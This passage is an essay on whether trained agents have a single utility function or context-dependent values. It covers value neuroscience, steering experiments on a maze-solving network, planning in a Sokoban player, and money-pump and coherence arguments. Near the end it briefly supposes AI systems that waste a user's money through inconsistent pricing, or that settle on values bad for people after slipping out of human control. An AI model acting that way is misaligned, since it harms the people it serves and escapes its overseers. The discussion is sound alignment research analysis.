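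In recordings from monkeys that saw one option at a time, activity in several value-related brain regions tracked the value of the first option. But when the second option appeared, the activity tracked the difference between their values.

Another difficulty is that a neuron may respond to what an option is rather than how much it is worth. In 2016, Rich and Wallis recorded from monkeys choosing among pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A classifier could identify the amount on offer from the recordings better than chance, but it could have done so even if the brain had four unrelated codes for four familiar rewards. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which researchers offer two rewards of 0.05 millilitres together, in a combination the monkey has never seen, and check whether the neurons respond as they do to a single reward of 0.10. They knew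 of nobody who had done this when they wrote. The experiment would directly test the requirement of a common scale, because unrelated codes would not sum in this way.

Some researchers argue that value is hard to tell apart from preference. Experimenters can change which of two items people prefer by drawing attention to one of them, which shouldn't alter what it is worth. Activity in the brain regions supposed to represent value changes along with the preference. If value is defined as whatever choices reveal, nobody can show that a neuron tracks value rather than preference. But if value can differ from what choices reveal, it is hard to say how to measure it. Value then has the same problem as a utility function that fits any behaviour.

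Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain often learns directly which action to take. They describe an algorithm called actor-critic, in which a critic learns how much reward to expect from each situation and an actor learns a tendency towards each action. When an action turns out better than the critic expected, the actor's tendency towards it grows. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor's tendencies may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These tendencies produce the best possible choice, but they don't encode that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

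The actor is a kind of trigger machine. The critic is more like the scoring machine, since it can rate a kitchen and a party on one scale. But it rates whole situations rather than the options within them, and the algorithm uses its ratings only for learning, not for choosing. An agent trained this way could contain a number that looks very much like utility, but changing that number after training would not change the agent's choices.

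In a 2015 experiment that Hayden and Niv cite, Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and separately which of another two was less likely to bring a punishment. They then offered pairs that mixed the two contexts. Given the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, people tended to choose the punishing one. This matched how the options had ranked in their original contexts, whereas anyone comparing them on one scale would have preferred an occasional reward to an occasional punishment.

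This is good evidence that people don't always carry values from one context to another, but it doesn't show that they have no values at all. Hayden and Niv grant that models in which the brain rescales values to the range on offer can also explain several effects of context, such as an irrelevant third option changing people's choices between two others. A similar model might explain this result. It would describe a machine between our two that stores a number for each food but keeps the kitchen numbers and the party numbers on separate scales. That machine would have a utility function in each place but none for the agent as a whole.

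There is also some evidence for causation. Clarke mentions experiments by Paul Glimcher that purport to find, for each option, a small group of neurons responsible for the inclination to choose it. If that is right, changing those neurons should change the choice. But changing a circuit in the trigger machine would also change its choice, so this evidence doesn't distinguish a utility from a push unless the effect carries over to other decisions.

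A system can choose well without representing a complete value for any option. A honeybee swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts to inspect potential sites, which differ in about twenty ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks three or four of these, not very accurately, and returns to signal how good the site seemed. Sites then compete for supporters until one wins. Hayden and Niv think that deliberation in the brain may follow similar principles. They accept that people can compute values when they need to, but deny that people normally choose this way.

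### A network with two goals in a maze

Researchers can test artificial networks more directly than brains, because they can read and overwrite every number inside them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt, supervised by Alex Turner and so from his side of the dispute. It examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

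In most mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 such mazes and tried to predict which way the network would go from the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance from the split to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the path. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and using the three distances raised that to 82.4%. So the choice of goal depended partly on the layout of the maze, as one would expect if each goal has its own triggers.

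A critic could still describe this result with a utility function. The logistic regression that Mini and colleagues used adds up weighted distances, and the critic could call the total "the utility of the cheese minus the utility of the corner". An agent that liked both places and disliked walking would produce a similar pattern. However, such an agent should care only about the length of the path. Straight-line distance still helped to predict the network's choice after allowing for path length, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the network even when the way round was long. The critic can add "looks close" to the utility function, but this effect is easier to explain as a visual cue that triggers an influence.

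Mini and colleagues then examined a layer halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By inspecting the channels, they found eleven that were active where the cheese was. To check that the network used these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

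The researchers could also redirect the network by hand. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 numbers in the layer, often made the network walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. In 13-by-13 mazes, the typical probability of each step towards the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

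This shows that a representation inside the network causes its choices, but that representation encodes where the cheese is, not how good it is. The scoring machine also needs a representation of where the food is, and we could send it to the wrong table by editing that representation. So the redirected network is compatible with either machine.

Another set of edits is more relevant to the dispute. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the second recording from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity in 100 mazes, the network became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference. They made a similar vector for the top right corner, and adding it drew the network to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. They could also apply both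 effects together without either interfering with the other.

Researchers can adjust the two influences separately, as we would expect of the trigger machine, but a scoring machine with separate entries for cheese and corner would also allow this. The cheese vector probably doesn't store the cheese's value, because adding it didn't make the cheese more attractive, though this could also happen if the value was already at its maximum. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network. On balance, the network looks more like the trigger machine, mainly because cheese behind walls attracts it. We still lack an edit that changes how much the cheese is worth to the network without changing its information about the maze.

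### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Networks trained by reward can also do more than react to cues. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so playing well requires thinking ahead. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a model of the puzzle to search. It had learned from 250 million moves and did three rounds of internal computation before each move.

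Networks of this kind were already known to play better with extra time to compute. This suggests planning but doesn't prove it, since a large collection of learned tricks might also benefit from the extra time. Bush and colleagues counted a network as planning only if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square, or that the player never would. Another predicted the direction of the player's next step onto the square, or that there would be none. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle themselves. They still did far better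 than probes of the same kind trained on the board instead of the network's activity, so the information must have come from the network.

Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some had gaps or mistakes. Bush and colleagues decoded the paths at successive moments to watch them develop. In one case, the network began with an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be impossible, and built a longer one. In another, it changed the target it had assigned to a box. It extended paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and worked on several at once. Bush and colleagues treat these examples as qualitative evidence and base their causal claim on interventions. By changing the representation of the plan, they could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different one. The plans also appeared during training at about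 the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation.

This supports the critics of shard theory on one point. Reinforcement learning produced planning in this network although nobody built it in, so an agent trained by reward need not remain a set of reflexes. Like the scoring machine, the Sokoban player predicts the consequences of its actions, which is the ability that lets an agent pack cake for the party while it is still in the kitchen.

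The box-pushing agent has only one kind of success, getting the boxes onto the targets. Comparing two routes to the same goal doesn't require a scale for valuing different goods, and the probes read out where the boxes would go, not how much anything was worth. Shard theorists can also accept planning, since even the baby's juice shard came to steer the baby towards juice that was out of sight. An agent might use the same planner to pursue healthy eating in kitchens and socializing at parties, with nothing that determines which matters more.

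To find a common scale, researchers would have to study a network that pursues several kinds of outcome, as some have begun to do by probing language models for utilities. A modified Sokoban would be a simpler place to start. They could reward two colours of box differently depending on wall colour, then look for a quantity inside the network that tracks each box's worth. If they raised that quantity for red boxes in blue rooms, a scoring machine would push more red boxes there and also give up more moves to reach a blue room from elsewhere, whereas a trigger machine would change only its behaviour inside blue rooms.

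## Whether inconsistent choosers can be exploited

Some critics argue that a competent agent wouldn't have context-dependent values, because anyone could take its money by dealing with it first in one context and then in another. This objection doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent. If the critics are right, we should treat context-dependence as a defect and expect capable systems to lack it.

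### Twenty cents

Suppose the apple-and-cake agent starts in the kitchen with a slice of cake. There it would rather have an apple, so it pays a trader one cent to swap. At the party it would rather have cake, so it pays another cent to swap back. It then goes home and starts again. After ten round trips it still has a slice of cake, but it has 20 cents less.

Whether the agent has lost anything depends on when it eats. Suppose it eats only once, at the tenth party. If it had refused every swap, it would have eaten the same cake at the same party and kept the 20 cents. So if it cares only about what it eats and how much money it has, its trading was a dominated strategy.

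Suppose it eats at every stop, and each cent changes a standing order for what the host will serve. Over ten round trips, it eats ten apples in the kitchen and ten slices of cake at parties. Without the trades, it would have eaten twenty slices of cake, so it has spent 20 cents to have apples where it wanted them. The scoring machine described earlier gave 3 to an apple in the kitchen, 2 to cake there and 0.4 to each coin. If a coin is a cent, each round trip gains the machine 1 for the apple and loses it 0.8 for the two cents, so it should make the trades. The trader profits as any shopkeeper does, by selling something the buyer wants.

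One way to tell these cases apart is to show the agent its trading record in the kitchen and again at the party, and ask each time whether it would rather have the money. If it says yes both times, it has lost by its own standards in both places. If it says yes only at the party, the trades were a loss by its values there but not by its values in the kitchen.

Even the agent that eats only once can avoid the loss if it thinks ahead. In the kitchen, it can predict that it will swap any apple for cake at the party. Buying the apple would therefore leave it with cake and two cents less, so it keeps the cake. Its ranking of the foods still changes with its surroundings, but the trader gets nothing. The agent might instead pay a cent for a lock that stops it from swapping the apple later. It would then eat the apple at the party, which is a good result by its kitchen ranking but a bad one by its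 party ranking.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the usual source for the general argument that inconsistent choosers can be exploited. It begins with someone whose preferences among pizza toppings run in a circle, and who pays for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

Yudkowsky's example about exchange rates is closer to the dispute over shards. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange she bought and accepted only two or three for each one she sold. Yudkowsky generalises that if no set of relative values fits all of someone's trades, they could have rearranged the trades to get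 more of one thing and no less of anything else.

Yudkowsky applies this argument to Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who would be ashamed to put a price on a life. If Robert saves as many lives as the money allows, his choices will look as if he had a single price for a life, though this can fail when an option costs more than what remains of the budget. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't prove there is a number in Robert's head. The argument therefore supports the behavioural reading of "has a utility function", but the mechanistic reading needs other evidence.

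Context-dependent prices can cost an agent money even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose an agent has 20 cents to stock its pantry and cares in every context about how many apples end up there. In the kitchen, where it thinks about health, it pays 4 cents an apple. At parties, apples cost 2 cents, but it won't pay more than 1. It ends up with five apples when it could have had ten for the same money. The loss occurs because apples and money carry over between contexts while the price the agent is willing to pay changes.

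Yudkowsky's argument applies only once we know what the agent wants. He says logic doesn't force anyone to value all apples equally, so someone may want an apple in the kitchen more than the same one at a party. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly limits such arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices could thwart. Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, though he admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration.

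### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviews the theorems cited in this debate and finds none proving that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in similar ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments don't constrain preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. It shows that a rule for choosing actions based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are nonzero for every possible circumstance. But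 it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley focused on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make it prefer that pot. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

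The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar. It might swap them for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer what it gives up in either swap. It has then lost a dollar for nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

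But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps, since it could equally well refuse either one. Thornley proposes that such an agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it won't accept A, so it keeps the album.

He also proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose it can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It will go on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z. That would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y, but then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on.

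This proof doesn't cover chance events. Imagine someone who can have either $10 or a concert ticket. Neither seems better to them, and they take the ticket. The concert is then cancelled, and the organiser offers $9 in compensation. Someone who applied the rule literally would refuse the $9 and go home with nothing. The natural fix is to apply the rule to whole plans, so that the $10 is compared with "take the ticket, and accept $9 if there is no concert".

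The rule would stop our trader after the agent had lost one cent. The agent starts with cake and 20 cents, and swaps them for an apple and 19 cents. At the party, the trader offers cake and 18 cents. The agent has to refuse, because this is worse than the cake and 20 cents it turned down. But at the party it prefers cake and 18 cents to an apple and 19 cents, so the rule makes it act against its preferences there. Thornley's proof doesn't apply, because this agent has no gap. It has a firm preference in each place, and the two preferences conflict. His proof does apply to an agent that feels both influences everywhere and prefers one option to another only when both influences favour it. Shard theory allows for both kinds of agent, so Thornley's objection protects only some of the agents that shard theorists describe.

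### Does the rule complete the preferences?

Critics of Thornley's rule say it makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete. After turning down A+, the agent will never swap B for A, so anyone who started watching then would conclude that it ranks B above A.

We can make the charge more general with some geometry. Suppose an agent has two influences, each with its own utility function, u₁ and u₂. Every plan the agent could follow gives each influence an expected utility, so we can draw the plans as points on a graph. If the agent can also choose between plans by tossing a coin, the points fill a region with no dents or holes. The undominated plans lie on its upper right edge, and for each of them there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, such that the plan maximises

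w₁ · u₁ + w₂ · u₂

An agent that follows an undominated plan is therefore doing something that a maximiser with a single utility function could also have done.

However, the weights are worked out after the choice and can differ from one problem to the next. Suppose we offer the agent A+ or B and it takes B. We then restart it with no memory of the first choice, offer it A or B, and it takes A. The first choice fits a complete ranking only if B is at least as good as A+, and the second only if A is at least as good as B. Together they would make A at least as good as A+, which is false. So the critics are right about any single plan but wrong about what the agent would do across separate problems. A utility function estimated in one test may therefore fail to predict the results of another.

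A reader of Thornley's essay complained instead that all theorems have assumptions and an English summary can't list every one. The reader offered a small theorem about an agent that can name the price it would pay for any swap. If nobody can pump money out of this agent, the swaps it will pay for never form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and maximising expected utility requires more than that. The reader had already noted that an agent with a price for every swap has complete preferences by assumption.

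### Would a capable system avoid exploitation?

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues that rationality requires all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so any doubt about completeness affects them too.

The argument for continuity also has a weaker conclusion. Bales describes an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but always prefers B to a gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. If the agent still prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, or even a one-in-a-billion chance. This is odd, but each penny buys some safety, so the agent never suffers a sure loss. A value that works as an absolute refusal, such as never taking any risk of poisoning a guest, can have this structure without exposing the agent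 to a money pump.

Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He wants to predict behaviour, so he uses "preference" to mean how an agent is disposed to choose, and he suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds under that definition. But he doubts that AI systems will be immune to exploitation, even where money pump arguments are sound.

One reason is that successful institutions are not immune. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and rank three proposals.

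| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company's board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Many companies still decide this way in a ruthless market. Bales infers that either being exploitable costs them little or voting has benefits that make up for it.

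Immunity to money pumps is also less useful than it seems. To exploit circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Exploiters usually have easier methods, such as fraud or threats, which work just as well on a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could spend on improving it in other ways, and exact maximising takes an impractical amount of computation if the system distinguishes many possible situations. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, so greater intelligence may not bring greater consistency, though he doesn't consider this decisive.

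The pantry example shows that an agent can lose out without anyone exploiting it, just by paying different prices in different places. Bales grants that ordinary events can lead an agent into such losses, but thinks this justifies only a limited immunity to them. He expects pressure to push AI systems to behave more like expected utility maximisers, mostly in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. If he is right, an agent that buys apples every day will probably settle on one price, while an agent that goes to one party a year may keep making bad swaps there indefinitely.

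### Wentworth's committees

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), four years before Thornley's essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that an agent can be safe from exploitation without having a single utility function. His example is an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni one, but would swap either for a pizza with both toppings. The agent never pays to get back to a pizza it traded away, so nobody can drain its money through repeated trades, yet no utility function over toppings describes its choices.

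Wentworth explained this agent as a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, who must both agree to any change. He argued that such a committee, perhaps with more members, can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. Because it needs unanimity, the committee tends to stay where it is, whereas Bales's board can cycle through the same options because it needs only a majority.

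His committees can also handle preferences that depend on the past. In his example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. "New York, arriving from Washington" and "New York, arriving from Philadelphia" count as separate states, and the traveller can't move between them. The apple-and-cake agent is similar, except that it walks back and forth between its two contexts. Its preferences don't form a circle within the kitchen or within the party, but walking between the two completes one, so the lack of a circle in each context isn't enough to protect it from exploitation.

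In 2023, Wentworth retracted his claim that such committees avoid dominated strategies. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better by making a contract. Their example is two people who have to share a pizza but rate the toppings differently.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Under the contract, each gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40% without the contract. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they get mushroom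 20% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 50%. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1, and John's from 2.1 to 2.2.

Once the committee has made every gain of this kind, it behaves like an agent with one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent has a reason to complete them. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps. For example, David and John ignore the future when they vote on a trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They also have to agree about which offers are likely.

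Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls the myopic veto rule. Suppose the pair have mushroom and know that they will be offered a swap to anchovy, then another to pepperoni. Under the veto rule, John refuses the first swap, so they keep the mushroom. But a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences could look ahead, see that the two swaps lead to something better than mushroom on both scales, and accept both without first completing its preferences.

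This answers the argument when the offers are known in advance. When they are uncertain, the agent has to choose among plans, and any undominated plan will maximise some weighted sum of David's and John's utilities. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that an agent that avoids waste will act like a maximiser within a single problem. But the agent can use different weights in another problem, so they haven't shown that it must settle on one utility function for good.

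### The toy coherence theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that moves from state to state in a world without chance. Its action can depend on the time and the current state, and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies can't be optimal for any values of the final states, except in the trivial case where all final states are equally good.

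Their example is a policy of always staying put in a world where the agent could move from any state to any other at each step. If the policy is optimal, no state can be better than the one the agent starts in, whichever that is, so all states must be equally good. Wentworth's pizza agent likewise keeps whichever pizza it has when choosing between pepperoni and mushroom.

The rest of the proof extends this idea. Suppose that at some time the agent moves to A from one state and to B from another, although it could have reached either one from both states. Its policy can be optimal only if A and B lead to equally good final states. If a chain of such conflicting choices connects all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if they are all equally good.

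Wentworth and Lorell's theorem answers Shah's point that every policy maximises something. They agree that any policy is optimal for some rewards if we can attach rewards to the steps along the way. But they say coherence arguments concern utility over particular things, which in their theorem are the final states. The theorem therefore applies to agents that act now to bring about some later state, but not to an agent that eats an apple in the kitchen because it wants one when it is there.

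It also doesn't imply that the 20-cent trades are a mistake without assuming that the agent likes money. If the agent can make at most one swap at each stop, the same trades would be optimal for someone who wanted to finish the last party with cake and as few cents as possible.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and has no memory beyond that state. Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof fails without the first assumption. The second excludes Thornley's rule, which depends on remembering what the agent has turned down. If we add a record of refusals to the state, two pizzas with the same topping but different records become different states, and choices that looked inconsistent may no longer conflict.

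A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that people in this debate move from the harmless behavioural reading to the mechanistic one, or to the claim that the system would pursue frightening outcomes, though no theorem establishes either.

### Garrabrant's objection to independence

The independence axiom requires a separate money pump, and Yudkowsky builds one from a version of Allais's choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and you get nothing if it lands heads.

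Suppose a switch decides which prize you will play for, and it is set to $1 million. Before the coin lands, you prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to change the switch. The coin lands tails. Now you prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to change it back, and you have spent two pennies to leave the switch where it was.

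Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of rational agents, questioned the second payment in a 2022 comment. You make that payment only if, after seeing tails, you stop caring about the possibility that the coin could have landed heads. An agent that still cares about that possibility is what Garrabrant calls updateless. It chooses a policy by considering all the ways things could go, and then follows it. If it prefers the 45% gamble before the toss, it pays one penny for the change it wants and then leaves the switch alone.

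Another example shows why an agent would want to be updateless. A stranger who can reliably predict what you would do tosses a coin. On tails, he asks you for $50. On heads, he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $50. An agent that would refuse at that point would change itself into one that pays, given the chance before the toss. Garrabrant infers that only updateless agents are stable when they reflect on how they make decisions. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that agents are not updateless.

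Garrabrant's objection removes one argument for the independence axiom, but it doesn't show that good agents violate it. People usually formulate updateless theories as maximising expected utility over policies, and Garrabrant said that nobody really understands decision theory yet. He also thought that trained systems probably won't be updateless, at least until people have lost control of them, though systems that can understand and modify themselves might become updateless. Bales mentions the objection only in a note.

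Updatelessness lets an agent keep unusual attitudes to risk without being exploited, but it doesn't do the same for the apple-and-cake agent's preferences. An updateless agent that planned in the kitchen to eat an apple at the party would eat the apple when it got there. If it instead adopted the policy "apple in the kitchen, cake at parties" from the start, a single ranking of policies would explain both choices.

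### What the arguments reach

The table applies these arguments to different kinds of context-dependence.

| What depends on context | Example | Can it cause a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting something that is used up on the spot | Eating an apple in the kitchen and cake at the party | No, because the trades buy better meals |
| The ranking of things that last | Swapping the food in the box and eating it at the end | Yes, unless the agent foresees its later choice |
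| The price paid for things that last | Paying 4 cents for a pantry apple in one place and refusing to pay 2 in another | Yes, even without a trader |
| Which of two incomparable things the agent sticks with | Keeping whichever pizza it has | Not if it looks ahead and remembers what it has turned down |
| Whether a risk is acceptable at all | Refusing any chance of poisoning a guest in the kitchen | No, though it may pay a fixed price to avoid tiny risks |
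| The attitude to a gamble before and after a coin toss | Changing the switch and changing it back | Yes, unless the agent is updateless |

Most of shard theory's examples, such as a baby reaching for juice, belong in the first row. An AI system that manages a budget for months and works on different tasks under different influences would belong in the third row whenever those tasks draw on the same money.

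## Whether many values would merge into one

An agent that pays different prices for the same apples in different places has a reason to stop doing so. Some people who accept that context-dependent values differ from a single utility function therefore expect the difference to disappear as agents become more capable. Turner partly shares this view. He has said he liked the word "shard" partly because it suggests a piece of a whole, and he guessed that the whole might be a utility function that an agent's values would eventually settle on.

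In 2021, Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave a general argument for expecting such a change. Shah's construction shows that any behaviour could come from an expected-utility maximiser, and many readers inferred that coherence arguments can't help predict how AI systems will behave. Grace replied that an argument can give us reason to expect some behaviours more than others, even if it rules none out. An agent's preferences can conflict even when everything it does fits some utility function. She imagined two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

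Her AI example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership whose only extra is morning classes, and takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what cost $5 before. If the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence.

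Grace described three ways in which such waste might lead to change. The agent might reform itself, the process that produces the agent might favour consistency, or consistent agents might beat inconsistent ones. One of these pressures can exist without the others. Suppose your AI system values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Grace accepts that the system faces no obvious pressure from within to change, since it may simply care more about red balls on Tuesdays. But you may not, and if you refuse to buy a red ball for $13 and the system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have paid $2 more than you needed to. You then have a reason to change the system, although it has no reason to change itself. Competition would add pressure only if the extra spending put the system at a disadvantage against rivals that spend less.

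### Dogs and diamonds

Turner and Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, discussed the internal pressure for values to merge in early 2024, in the comments on Turner's essay *Dreams of AI alignment*. Wei Dai asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser, either because the shards reached a compromise or because some of them took control.

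Turner imagined an agent that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. Sometimes it daydreams about dogs when it should be working, so it ends up with fewer diamonds and also looks after fewer dogs. The daydreaming is bad by both values, so an agent with enough time and ability to change itself would adopt a way of deciding in which the two don't interfere. No internal negotiation is needed, as long as the agent would prefer the same change whichever value was active.

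For example, suppose the agent has ten hours a day. It plans to spend six on diamonds and four with its dogs, but loses an hour of each to thinking about the other.

| Arrangement | Useful hours on diamonds | Useful hours with dogs | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With interruptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Without, favouring dogs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Without, as planned | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Without, favouring diamonds | 7 | 3 | 0 |

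Each of the last three arrangements is at least as good as the first for both values. We can describe all three with one kind of utility function. If the agent spends x hours on diamonds, let its utility be

w · ln(x) + (1 − w) · ln(10 − x)

where w is the weight on diamonds, and the logarithms make each extra hour worth less than the one before. The best choice is x = 10w, so a weight of 0.5 gives five hours on diamonds, 0.6 gives six and 0.7 gives seven. The agent has a good reason to stop wasting two hours, but that reason doesn't tell it which weight to adopt.

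Turner granted that a wide range of shard-based agents would end up maximising expected utility, though he considered this a fairly mild claim. In his view, the values come first and the agent adopts a utility function as a measure to serve them, so it would reject a function whose results it disliked. For example, an agent that valued dogs and diamonds might foresee that maximising some function would fill the universe with tiny objects that technically counted as dogs and diamonds. Both values would then give it reason to reject that function.

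He also thought the agent would become consistent mainly in situations it expected to meet, because working out what to do in bizarre situations that will probably never arise would waste computation. *Dreams of AI alignment* defines utility as a unit for making decisions that an agent creates after it has dealt with the inefficiencies it expects to run into. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, by the forum writer DragonGod, quotes another remark in which Turner compares utility to a measuring stick that is useful in certain situations. It helps someone who cares about dogs and diamonds make sensible large-scale plans, but it doesn't give that person one utility function for every context.

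Wei Dai asked what improved procedure an agent would adopt after two of its values interfered with each other, if not explicit maximisation of a utility function that fully represented both. Maximising such a function would guarantee that the two never interfered again, even in unforeseen situations. It would also make merging with similar agents easier. He thought this outcome was the best guess about advanced AI, but didn't claim it was inevitable.

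How far an agent's values merge therefore depends partly on the effort involved. An agent with a settled routine can remove most of its waste with a few local rules, such as "don't think about dogs at work". An agent that constantly meets new situations would need a new rule each time, so a general function might take less effort. Wei Dai's guess is more plausible for AI systems that people expect to handle unfamiliar problems over long periods, although a complete utility function would also be harder for those systems to work out.

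The first of his three further objections was that shards might pick a bad utility function by mistake, since individual shards don't have to be clever or rational. Turner's safeguard works only if the agent foresees the bad results and one of its existing values responds to them. The baby's early juice shard, which reacted to a pouch within reach, couldn't have assessed a plan for the whole universe.

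Wei Dai's second objection was that a utility function could suit the AI system and still be bad for us. The system's values, and their relative strength, would probably not match ours exactly. The agent in the example divides its day between dogs and diamonds, and its reasons for removing waste would not lead it to leave any time for people. Turner's argument gives us reason to expect that a reformed agent will still care about what it cared about before, but to conclude that it will be safe, we would also have to know that its original values were safe. The third objection was that competition might force AI systems to become more like maximisers before they were ready.

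### Which values survive reflection

The range of acceptable weights in the example is narrow, and either end of it leaves the agent with plenty of both dogs and diamonds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks real conflicts between values can have much more varied outcomes. He argued this against *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, in which Turner described how a developer might train an AI system to care about diamonds and how it might keep caring as it became more intelligent. The paper's subject comes from a puzzle posed by MIRI researchers: build an AI system that definitely maximises the amount of diamond.

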